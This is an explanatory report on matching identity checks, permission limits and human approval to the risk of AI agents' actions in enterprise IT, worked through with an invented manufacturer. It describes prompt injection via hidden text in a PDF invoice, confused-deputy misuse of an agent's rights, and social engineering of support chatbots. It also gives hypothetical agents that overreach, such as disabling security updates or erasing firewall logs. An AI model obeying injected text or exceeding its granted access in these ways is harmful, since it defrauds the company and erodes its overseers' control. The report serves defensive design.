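# Matching identity checks, permissions and human approval to the risk of AI agents' actions in enterprise IT

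## What agents do in enterprise IT and what each check prevents

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools. A tool is any function that another system offers to the agent, such as searching a knowledge base, resetting a password or drafting a payment. A tool call is one request to a tool with its arguments, such as "add user X to group Y". Companies have long had rules about which employees may make which changes to their accounts, devices and money. These rules fit agents badly because an agent may act at one person's request, with another person's credentials, based on text that a third person wrote. One remedy is to sort an agent's possible actions into tiers by risk. Each tier requires an identity check, a limit on permissions and, where the risk warrants it, approval by a named person before the action runs.

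Software companies already sell agents for this work. In February 2026 ServiceNow, which makes software for help desks and other office processes, introduced an agent that handles password resets, requests for software access and network faults from start to finish, according to its subsidiary Moveworks. *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a worker could not log in to the company's private network. The agent traced the fault to the worker's one-time login token, refreshed it and confirmed the fix. By May, Fortune (2026) reported, ServiceNow had added agents for finance, procurement and security, and said that its own agent resolved help-desk cases 99% faster than human staff. That figure does not show how many cases the agent resolved wrongly.

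Vendors offer similar products for finance departments. Oracle offers an agent that takes in invoices from email and PDF files, matches them to purchase orders and receipts, and routes them for approval and payment. SAP describes an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers payments. It also describes functions that verify bank accounts before payment.

Orrin Valves, an invented manufacturer with 1,200 employees, uses two such agents. Its service-desk agent answers employees in the company chat and can reset passwords, unlock accounts and change group membership, which at Orrin determines who can open which files and applications. Its accounts-payable agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, and prepares payments in the finance system.

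### One request, from message to effect

Ruth, a sales analyst at Orrin, tells the service-desk agent that she is covering for a colleague this month and needs to see the customer price lists. The chat program passes on her message and the account she sent it from. The agent's software assembles a single text for the model, containing Orrin's standing instructions, a description of each tool, Ruth's message, and whatever the agent has looked up, in this case a help article and two old support tickets. The model then produces a structured line of output that names a tool, "add to group", and gives two arguments, Ruth's user name and the group Pricing-Read.

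So far nothing at Orrin has changed, because the line is only text. The agent's software then sends the line, with a credential, to the directory, which stores accounts and groups. The directory adds Ruth to the group and returns a confirmation, and the agent tells Ruth that she has access.

Orrin can add checks at three points along this path. When the message arrives, it can check who is writing. It can also install a policy decision point between the model's output and the directory. This component sits outside the agent and allows each tool call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. At the directory, the credential sent with the call can limit what the call may do.

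*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the decision to allow an action should be made at the moment of the tool call. In its account, the model only proposes an action, and something outside the model has to authorize it. An instruction to the model such as "ask before you change a sensitive group" therefore does not count as a check, because an attacker may mislead the same model that applies the rule. The review also describes a trade-off: a check close to the model can draw on the whole conversation but is easier to bypass, while one close to the target system is hard to bypass but has little context. For example, Orrin's directory can reliably refuse a call, but it has no record that Ruth asked only to read.

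### The terms, as Orrin uses them

Identity proofing means establishing who a person is in the real world. The *Glossary* of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as collecting, validating and verifying information about a person until there is assurance that they are who they claim to be. Orrin does this when it hires Ruth and inspects her passport. It has to do it again if she loses her phone and laptop and asks for a new password, because she then has nothing left to sign in with.

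Authentication is the everyday check that whoever makes a request controls the credentials of a known principal. A principal is any person or program that a system can identify and grant rights to. Ruth authenticates each morning with a key on her phone, and each agent authenticates with its own key when it calls the directory or the finance system. NIST's guidelines cover only people, but an older definition also covers agents because it allows for requesters other than people. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If Orrin's two agents shared one account, nobody could tell from the records which of them had acted.

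Authorization is the decision about whether an authenticated principal may take a particular action. Ruth's sign-in establishes that she is Ruth, and a separate rule allows sales analysts like her to read price lists but not edit them.

Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions that its current task needs. It is usually cited to Saltzer and Schroeder, who made it one of their eight design principles and applied it to every program and every user. Saltzer had credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in a slightly earlier memo on a shared operating system, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973). He also noticed that most violations arose from short-term programming convenience. When a new agent is given an administrator's account today, the reason is usually the same. At Orrin, the accounts-payable agent may read invoices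 and purchase orders and prepare payments. It may not release a payment or edit a supplier's bank details, because matching invoices requires neither.

Separation of duties is the rule that no single principal may both request and approve a sensitive action. Its aim, according to the US government's catalogue of security controls, is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion" (quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*), so that a dishonest person would need an accomplice. Orrin's accounts-payable agent prepares a payment and a treasury clerk releases it. The rule would fail if Orrin gave the release to a second agent running under the same account, because one principal would then both request and approve the payment.

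An approval is a named person's decision to allow one specific action before it runs. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", which brings in human judgment about the need for access before the system permits it.

### Four ways an action goes wrong

An impostor may write to the service desk as Ruth, claim to have lost her phone and ask for a password reset. Human help desks have always faced this trick, and agents face it too. Hackers say they took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file, as 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. If the impostor has stolen Ruth's password or her unlocked laptop, they can also pass an ordinary sign-in check.

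Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose Orrin receives a PDF invoice with an instruction in tiny grey type to update the supplier's bank details before paying. The agent has to read the invoice to do its job, and the model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as Orrin's own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in December 2025 that current defences, such as training models to prioritise genuine instructions, try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one.

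Its author compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection completely, but he thought it very possible that nobody will ever be able to do the same for prompt injection, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his advice to reduce the risk and impact, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

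The remaining risk of prompt injection matters more when an agent makes payments than when it writes text. Surapani and colleagues accept that better-trained models follow injected instructions less often, but note that a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If each poisoned invoice independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent fifty would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

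An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It can overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for. For example, Ruth asks to see the price lists and the agent adds her to Pricing-Admin, whose members can change them. It can also misread a vague request, as when a manager asks it to clean up unused accounts and it disables those of two people on parental leave. Or it may satisfy the wording of its goal in a harmful way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime.

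The remaining failure is the confused deputy, a trusted program led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the incident that gave the failure its name, at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

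Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and itself, and had no way to indicate which it was using. He added that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. Connecting a new tool can cause the same problem in an agent that has behaved well for months.

For example, Leo, an intern at Orrin, signs in properly under his own name and asks the service-desk agent to add him to Payroll-Admin. Leo doesn't have permission to change that group, but the agent's account can change every group. The directory checks the agent's credential, confirms that its account has permission, and makes the change.

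Prompt injection is arguably a variety of the same problem. The NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and Surapani and colleagues classify injection in a similar way. The two are still worth separating because one remedy works much better on Leo's request than on the poisoned invoice. If the policy decision point compares each call with the rights of the person who asked, Leo's request fails. The call prompted by the invoice can still pass, because the person on record is a real accounts clerk who may well be entitled to edit supplier details.

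### What each control stops and misses

The table lists these failures alongside the three controls. "Identity check" covers identity proofing, authentication and step-up authentication, in which a person who is already signed in must provide fresh or stronger proof before a riskier action.

| Failure | Identity check | Permission limit | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor makes the request | Stops anyone without the employee's credentials. Misses a thief who has them, or who talked the desk into resetting them. | Caps the loss at what the real employee could obtain. Misses everything below that cap. | Stops it if the approver reaches the employee by a known route. Misses it if the approver sees only a familiar name. |
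| Prompt injection redirects the agent | Misses it: the employee and the agent are both genuine. | Stops calls outside the task. Misses a harmful call of a kind the task requires. | Stops it if the approver compares the exact action with an independent record. Misses it if the approver relies on the agent's summary. |
| Agent misreads or overreaches | Misses it, for the same reason. | Stops the excess where the agent lacks the right. Misses a wrong choice among permitted actions. | Stops it if the approver can see what the user asked for. Misses a plausible error. |
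| Confused deputy lends its rights | Misses it alone, but supplies the name against which to check rights. | Stops it if the rule tests the requester's rights too. Misses it if the rule tests only the agent's. | Stops it if the approver sees who asked. Misses it if the request appears to come from the agent. |

Even perfect identity checks would not stop the poisoned invoice at Orrin. A clerk in accounts payable signs in with a hardware key and starts the morning's run. The agent presents its own key, which nobody has stolen, to the finance system. It then reads the grey line in the invoice and issues a call to change the supplier's bank account. Every identity check passes because the clerk and the agent are who they appear to be. Surapani and colleagues make the more general point that a valid access token proves that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits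 the current task.

Least privilege stops this attack because Orrin's agent has no permission to edit bank details. But an attacker could still use a hidden line to tell the agent to treat an inflated invoice as matching its purchase order and prepare the payment. Preparing payments is the agent's job, so Orrin can't remove that permission and still use the agent. A fixed rule that compares the invoice amount with the purchase order amount would catch the simplest form of this attack. A person has to review invoices that have no purchase order and disputes about what the supplier delivered.

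A person should not have to review every action. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. Even an attentive approver depends on what the screen shows, and if the agent writes the summary, the text that misled the agent can also shape the summary.

Approval also depends on the other two controls, identity checks and permissions. The treasury clerk's approval is reliable only if Orrin has authenticated the clerk; otherwise a thief could request a payment with one stolen session and approve it with another. The agent's permissions must also prevent it from acting without approval. If the accounts-payable agent's credential could release payments directly, the approval step would work only as long as the agent kept asking for approval, and an injected instruction can change that behaviour.

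How much each control matters therefore depends on the action. For a password reset, the main danger is an impostor, and limiting the agent's permissions helps little because the agent needs permission to reset passwords to do its job. For a change of group membership, the confused deputy problem matters more, since the agent could use its own permissions to make a change the requester isn't allowed to make. Checking the requester's permissions settles most of these cases without human approval. A payment prepared from an emailed invoice starts with text from outside the company, so identity checks help least, and the main protections are the limit on the agent's permissions and the person who releases the money.

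## Listing and rating an agent's actions

Orrin has to know what its agents can do before it chooses controls, because the right ones depend on the action. It lists every tool each agent can reach, works out what each tool can do with different arguments, and rates each resulting action for risk.

Government advice on agents calls for a similar exercise. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, announced on 1 May 2026, tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match (CISA, 2026). CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

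The agencies add that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise a poisoned invoice that misled Orrin's accounts-payable agent could also mislead it about whether to ask for approval.

The guidance gives no scale for impact and no way to estimate likelihood. It names a few actions where errors could do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which taken literally would rule out Orrin's payment agent. This seems to conflict with its advice on human approval for high-impact actions, though the agencies may mean low-risk tasks as a starting point, since elsewhere they recommend gradual deployment. Either way, a company has to rate its agents' actions before it can follow the advice.

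### Listing the tools

The obvious starting point is the list of tools the agent's software gives the model. Many agents get this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The server's owner can change the set at any time, so Orrin records the tools and versions it has reviewed and blocks the rest, as the six agencies recommend.

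Orrin also has to check what each agent's credential permits, which may be more than its tools can do. For example, if the service-desk agent's directory account can delete users, the inventory should list deletion even though none of the agent's tools can do it yet. A new tool, or someone who stole the agent's key, could use that permission immediately.

A useful rough sort at this stage separates actions that read data, actions that analyse it and actions that change something. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 tools from public MCP servers this way. Judging by downloads, tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the tools serve software development, so the figures are weak evidence about a finance department.

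Stein also separates narrow tools, such as one that sends a cryptocurrency payment, from general ones, such as one that controls a mouse. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a general tool such as a browser, so an inventory of its actions would be incomplete. If Orrin's agents had such a tool, Orrin would have to rate it by the worst action the signed-in account allows, or replace it with several narrow tools.

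### One tool, several actions

Each risk rating should cover a tool together with a range of arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses four risk levels for an agent that handles calendars, email and files. Examples, from lowest to highest risk, are searching a calendar, drafting an email, sending an email to an outsider and permanently deleting a file. The level depends on how reversible the call is and how far its effects spread, so one tool can appear at several levels. Younesi offers the scheme as a research annotation, not a security standard, but the principle also applies to company systems.

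Whether a tool reads or writes can depend on the arguments it receives. A database tool that accepts any query, for example, can count the overdue invoices or delete them. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing security patches. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. An inventory that recorded only "can write files" would list patching a laptop and erasing the evidence in firewall logs as the same action.

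An action's risk also depends on its target. A script that resets every password does no harm in a test directory of invented users, but in the live directory it would lock out 1,200 people. Orrin should check what a test system contains before relying on the label, because some hold a copy of real data. Reading that copy is as sensitive as reading the original, even though changing it is harmless.

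For payments, the difference can be a single number. The accounts-payable agent makes the same call to prepare $50 or $50,000. (A fraudster can also split a large sum into small ones, which a rule about single calls will not catch.)

Some of the facts needed to rate an action are missing from the call. "Add Ruth to Pricing-Read" gives the group's name but not what its members can open. Someone at Orrin has to keep a table of groups and what each one grants, and any group missing from the table should get the highest rating until someone has reviewed it.

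### Rating six actions

Orrin uses five criteria, three of which come from the agencies' guidance. The other two, effect outside the company and sensitivity of data, appear in several research schemes. For example, *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools by scope of impact, reversibility and data sensitivity. The boundaries below are Orrin's own, and a bank or a hospital would set different ones.

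| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm from one wrong call | Up to $1,000, or a day's work for one person | Up to $25,000, or a day's work for one department | More than that |
| Likelihood | Only a few named staff can prompt the call | Any employee can prompt it | Someone outside the company can prompt it or influence its arguments |
| Difficulty of reversal | Orrin can restore everything | Orrin can undo the change but not all its effects | Orrin cannot undo it, or needs an outsider's help |
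| Effect outside the company | None | Possible through a later step | Direct |
| Sensitivity of data | Any employee may see it | Some departments may see it | Payroll, health or login data |

Applied to three actions of each agent, the criteria give these ratings:

| Action | Harm | Likelihood | Reversal | Outside effect | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a sales analyst's password | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
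| Add a user to Pricing-Read | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Add a user to Payroll-Admin | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Read an invoice and its purchase order | Low | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Prepare a $50 payment | Low | High | High | High | Medium |
| Prepare a $50,000 payment | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Orrin rates each action as if no later check existed, so the payment rows may look too severe, given that no money moves until the treasury clerk releases it. If the ratings counted the clerk's review, the payment would rate low, and somebody could then use that low rating to justify removing the review.

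Likelihood is the weakest of the five criteria. Orrin has no useful record of how often agents go wrong, and a year without incidents is little evidence of safety because an attack could start at any time. Orrin therefore rates exposure, meaning who can cause the call or influence its arguments. Nearly everything the accounts-payable agent does rates high, since its work starts with mail from outside, so the criterion is more useful for comparing the two agents than for ranking one agent's actions.

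*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five grades of reversibility. An action may have an exact inverse, or one that works only under certain conditions, such as before a deadline. The company may be able to make up for the action at a cost, such as a cancellation fee. Or the action may use something up for good, or have an effect outside the system. Adding Leo to Payroll-Admin counts as fully reversible on this scale because removing him is an exact inverse, but removing him doesn't erase any salaries he has copied. Orrin rates how reversible the consequences are, so the group changes get a medium.

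Reversibility is also a poor rating by itself. Kang and colleagues built a gate that refuses any call scoring below 0.80 for reversibility, and tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Across six models and these three settings, average task scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. In the shop tasks, the two strongest models each lost more than 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores do not measure harm prevented, so the gate may have stopped some real damage. Still, customers often want irreversible actions, and a gate that checks only reversibility cannot distinguish these from mistakes.

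Orrin keeps a rating for each action instead of adding the ratings into one score for each agent. A total can make an agent with many low-risk tools look riskier than an agent with one high-risk tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, assigns a weight of 0.5 to a tool that reads internal data and 5 to one that makes an irreversible change, such as a wire transfer. If the weights are simply added, an agent with forty read-only tools scores 20 and an agent that can only wire money scores 5.

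### Letting a model write the labels

Two agents are few enough to rate by hand, but a company with hundreds of tools will want a model to make a first pass. Yan (2026) tested how well this works in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which also reports a user study of permission rules. Yan gathered 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and picked 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool could do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), what kind of sensitive data it handled, and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine a language model's instructions, then ran the model on the other 100 without changing the instructions again.

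A tool can have several action labels. The model gave 69.0% of the unseen tools exactly the same set of action labels as the people did. When only the main action had to match, agreement was 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for outside effects. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the people's full set of action labels for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for simple keyword matching.

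The stricter measure matters more for security, because the missing label may be the one that marks a dangerous effect. Suppose a tool updates a supplier's record and also emails the supplier. If the model labels the tool only as "modify", the rating won't account for the email sent outside the company.

Yan also simulated rules that forbid a whole category of action, such as deletion. With the model's labels, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, since just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five got different action labels between runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. Yan concludes that the labeller is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

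The method would probably do better on ordinary tools than on this test set, which was chosen to be hard. But the figures also overstate how well the method works in one respect. The human labellers read only the name, description and schema, as the model did, so agreement between them cannot reveal a tool whose description is wrong.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.93% of 19,200 tool descriptions did not match the code behind them. In one illustration, a tool described as searching local files by name might instead delete the file, or run the search and also upload the search term to an outside server. Many mismatches are less alarming, since the tool often does less than its description says. The researchers used a language model to judge the matches, so their figure includes its errors. Even so, a company that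 rates hundreds of tools from their descriptions should expect to get some badly wrong.

MCP lets developers attach risk labels to their tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: the tool only reads, it can destroy something, repeating the call is safe, or it reaches outside systems. But these labels are the developer's own claims. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the MCP specification, client software is supposed to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server, and to treat an unlabelled tool as destructive.

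That cautious default is sensible because scanning code for warning signs misses many dangerous tools. Yao and colleagues scanned MCP code for verbs, labels and descriptions that suggest a tool is destructive. When they then listed every tool in 40 of the code repositories, the scan had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

Even an accurate description of a tool doesn't distinguish between individual calls to it. Yan's labeller assigns labels when it first encounters a tool and doesn't check the arguments of later calls. At Orrin, "add to group" would have the same label whether the group was Pricing-Read or Payroll-Admin. Rating the tool by its worst use would subject Ruth's harmless request to the checks meant for payroll, while rating it by its usual use would let Leo's request to join Payroll-Admin pass as routine.

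*SafeToolBench* (2025) assesses a tool separately from the values passed to it, which suits Orrin better. A model can draft the labels for each tool. The people who run the directory and the finance system then check every tool that can change something, by reading its code or trying it in a test system. They write the rules about the values themselves.

### What single ratings miss

A company can rate every action correctly and still overlook their combined effect. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents partly because of gatekeeping, where an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for someone else. Orrin's service-desk agent cannot open the payroll files, but it can add people to the group that can, which a review of the agent's read access would miss.

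Parisel's other argument, about composition, is that an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents do with its output. Suppose Orrin also lets the service-desk agent mark IT equipment as received, because employees tend to report deliveries in the chat. A dishonest supplier has a genuine order from Orrin for twelve monitors at $400 each.

1. An accomplice at Orrin tells the service-desk agent that the monitors have arrived, and the agent marks the order as received. This changes one stock record, which anyone in IT can correct in seconds.
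2. The supplier emails an invoice for $4,800. The accounts-payable agent reads it, which changes nothing.
3. The agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and all three agree.
4. The agent prepares the payment, as it should for a matching invoice.
5. The treasury clerk sees a complete match and releases the money.

No monitors arrived, but one chat message was enough to change the delivery record, which was supposed to be an independent check on the invoice. Both agents did what Orrin had set them up to do, and nobody injected a prompt. "Mark as received" had a low rating because the person who rated it was thinking about stock records.

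To search for such links, Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel keeps the arrow only if the agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation. To measure distance, Parisel arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and departments at depth 2. If the smallest unit containing two systems is at depth D, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before the multiplier, two systems in the same department are 1/32 apart, and two that share only the company are 1/2 apart.

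Orrin's service-desk agent writes to IT's directory, and its accounts-payable agent reads Finance's invoices. With IT and Finance as separate divisions, the distance is at least 1/2. The threshold is a policy choice. Parisel's worked example sets it at about 0.22, which would keep this arrow. Parisel then defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. For the service-desk agent, that includes preparing payments.

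The method has been tested only on an invented company. It treats every possible route as a real one, so it will probably flag many harmless links. It ignores timing. It also ignores what an action does, so it puts reading a record and deleting it at distance zero from each other. Orrin can therefore use the method to find links to check, but still needs its own ratings to judge how much a link matters.

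With only two agents, Orrin does not need the arithmetic. Next to each action that changes something, it notes who reads the result and what they do because of it. If that later action has a higher rating, Orrin gives the earlier one the same rating. "Mark as received" therefore rates as high as the payment it helps to trigger, unless Orrin removes that tool from the agent and has the warehouse confirm deliveries. Kang and colleagues similarly score a sequence of calls by its least reversible step.

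## Setting the tiers and their thresholds

Orrin has rated its agents' actions on five criteria. To turn the ratings into checks, it has to decide how many tiers to have, what each one requires and where the boundaries lie.

### Published schemes

Published schemes agree that an agent may look up harmless information by itself and that a person decides on anything that could do serious harm. They differ on the actions in between.

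AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, has three tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent carries them out on its own. "Notify" actions are medium-risk, so the agent proceeds and an operator is notified. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, so they wait for a person's approval. AWS tells customers to write the tiers as rules at the gateway that every tool call passes through, rather than only in a document.

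Notification works only if someone can undo the action before it does harm. If the service-desk agent wrongly adds Ruth to Pricing-Read, the owner of the price lists can remove her the same afternoon. But if a payment goes to the wrong supplier, the notice may arrive after the money has left.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that several agents approve a moderate-stakes action before it is taken, and that a human also approve it if the stakes are high. The benefit of using several agents depends on how much they differ, which the agencies don't specify. If one reviewing agent misses 10% of poisoned invoices, two agents that fail independently would both miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model reading the same grey line in the same PDF might both miss nearly 10%. Orrin would benefit more from a second check that works differently, such as a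 fixed rule that uses the purchase order and not the invoice text.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* rates each tool's risk as low, medium or high. The factors include whether the tool can write data, whether someone can reverse its effects, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can trigger an automated check before the tool runs or a handover to a person, and OpenAI leaves the developer to decide which ratings trigger which response. OpenAI also recommends a handover after too many failed attempts, whatever the tool's rating. That would suit Orrin's accounts-payable agent, because if the agent needs five tries to match an invoice to a purchase order, the match is suspect.

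AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* also rates whole systems. Scope 1 systems only read or advise, and scope 2 systems need a person's approval for every change. Scope 3 systems make changes within set limits once a person has started them, and scope 4 systems can also start work on their own. A system that can make even one change without approval is in scope 3 or higher. Orrin's service-desk agent therefore belongs in scope 3 if it can add Ruth to Pricing-Read without approval, even if every change to Payroll-Admin needs approval. The scope can help Orrin decide how closely to monitor an agent, but it is too coarse to set the checks for a single call.

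### Orrin's four tiers

Orrin adopts AWS's three tiers, strengthens the middle one with automatic checks, and adds a fourth for actions that an agent may never take.

| Tier and examples | Identity check | Permission limit | Approval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Automatic.** Read an invoice and its purchase order. | Ordinary sign-in by the person; the agent's own key. | Read only, and only what the person may see. | None. | The call, its arguments, the person and the agent. |
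| **2. Notify.** Reset a sales analyst's password; add a user to Pricing-Read; prepare a $50 payment. | Step-up authentication for account changes. New identity proofing if the person cannot sign in. | Only the listed changes, only if the person has the right to ask for them, and within daily totals. | None. Fixed rules test each call, and the owner of the account, group or order gets a notice. | As tier 1, plus the rules' results, the notice and the steps to undo the change. |
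| **3. Approve.** Add a user to Payroll-Admin; prepare a $50,000 payment. | Step-up authentication for the requester and the approver. | A just-in-time credential, which the system issues for this one call and which expires soon after. | A named person other than the requester. | As tier 2, plus the approver, the reason, the time and what the approver saw. |
| **4. Never.** Release a payment; edit a supplier's bank details; mark an order as received; change an agent's permissions; delete logs. | No identity check unlocks the action. | The agent's credential lacks the permission. | No approval unlocks it. A person does the work directly in the target system. | Every attempt, with an alert to the security team. |

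An action rated high for harm or data sensitivity goes in tier 3. Of the remaining actions, those that change something go in tier 2, and those that only read data go in tier 1.

Orrin puts an action in tier 4, regardless of its ratings, when the agent could use it to disable another control. An agent that released payments would end the separation of duties between itself and the treasury clerk. One that marked orders as received could create the delivery record that the other agent relies on. The six agencies also say that agents should not modify their own privileges. They are more lenient about logs, which they would let an agent delete once a person has reviewed and approved the request. Orrin's agents have no reason to delete logs, so Orrin loses nothing by being stricter.

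The treasury clerk still releases every payment. In tier 3, the clerk compares each payment with its purchase order and delivery record before releasing it, and the release counts as an approval. In tier 2, the clerk looks over the total and the list of payees, then releases the day's small payments as a batch. This release does not count as an approval because nobody has examined each payment.

The order in which the policy decision point applies its rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and sends whatever remains to a person. Suppose Orrin lets any manager add staff to groups the manager owns, and an IT manager owns the group that grants the service-desk agent its permissions. If automatic permissions came first, the manager could ask the agent to add itself to that group, and the call would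 run before the policy decision point checked it against the prohibition.

Sending calls that no rule covers to a person is a safer default than letting them run, but it can fill the queue. Orrin refuses calls to tools that it has not reviewed. Only unexpected uses of a reviewed tool, such as a change to a group missing from Orrin's table, go to a person.

Orrin's scheme differs from AWS's on small payments. A payment is hard to reverse, so under AWS's definition even a $50 payment would need approval. Orrin can justify leaving such a payment in tier 2 only if a review would cost more than it saves.

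### When a review pays

Suppose a fraction *p* of the requests for some action are harmful, and each harmful one that goes through costs Orrin *L*. Without a review, the expected loss per request is *p·L*.

With a review, Orrin pays *c* each time, mainly for the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer refuses a share *d* of the harmful requests, the rest still cost *p·(1 − d)·L* on average. The reviewer also wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good requests, and if each wrong refusal costs *V*, this adds *(1 − p)·f·V*. The review pays when these three amounts together come to less than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

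*p·L·d > c + (1 − p)·f·V*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents and the right side is the price of having a reviewer.

The figures in this supplier payment example are invented. One request in a thousand is harmful (*p* = 0.001). A review takes five minutes of a clerk's time at $60 an hour (*c* = $5). The clerk wrongly refuses 2% of good payments (*f* = 0.02), and correcting each mistake costs $10 (*V* = $10). The right side is 5 + 0.999 × 0.02 × 10, or about $5.20. If the clerk refuses half of the harmful payments (*d* = 0.5), the review pays for itself once *L* exceeds 5.20 ÷ 0.0005, or about $10,400. If the clerk refuses only 13.6% of them, *L* has to exceed about $38,200.

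On these figures, a $50 payment belongs in tier 2. Its expected loss is five cents, so even a perfect review would cost about a hundred times what it could save. Orrin set the boundary for high harm at $25,000 before doing any arithmetic, and that amount is right if the clerk refuses about 21% of harmful payments. If the clerk refuses a larger share, Orrin should require approval at a lower amount.

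A payment of $20,000 falls between the two thresholds and has an expected loss of $20. The weak reviewer prevents $2.72 of that loss and costs $5.20, so Orrin would save money by dropping the review. But a $20 expected loss is still worth spending money to reduce, so Orrin needs a different check. For example, a fixed rule could compare the bank account on the invoice with the one Orrin last paid, at perhaps ten cents a call. If the rule stopped 30% of harmful payments and wrongly stopped 2% of good ones, it would prevent $6 of loss for about 30 cents. Orrin could also try to improve the review, for instance by showing the clerk the purchase order instead of the agent's summary.

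Adding one check affects how worthwhile the others are. If a rule stops half of the harmful payments before the clerk sees them, *p* falls to 0.0005 and the threshold for a clerk who catches half of the remainder doubles to about $20,800. The clerk may also catch less than half of the remainder, since the frauds that pass the rule are probably harder to spot.

The review cost *c* exceeds the reviewer's wages when several tasks wait for the same person. At Orrin, a five-minute review of a routine payment costs more on the last day of the month, when forty suppliers are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one human and can search for missing information, carry on with other work or ask. Each answer delays every other task in the queue, so the study recommends charging each question for the attention it uses. Its agents ask for information, not permission, and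 the model assumes that every human answer is correct, so it helps with *c* but not with *d*.

The harder problem is estimating *p* and *L*. The table shows the loss above which a review pays, with the other figures unchanged.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Reviewer refuses 50% of them | Reviewer refuses 13.6% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,040 | $3,820 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,400 | $38,200 |
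| 1 in 10,000 | $104,000 | $382,000 |

Orrin cannot easily tell which row it is in. If 3 in 1,000 requests were harmful, it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in its first thousand. Some frauds also go unnoticed, so a record that shows no fraud may still contain some. The threshold also affects *p*, because once suppliers learn that Orrin reviews payments above $10,000, a dishonest one will send an invoice for $9,900.

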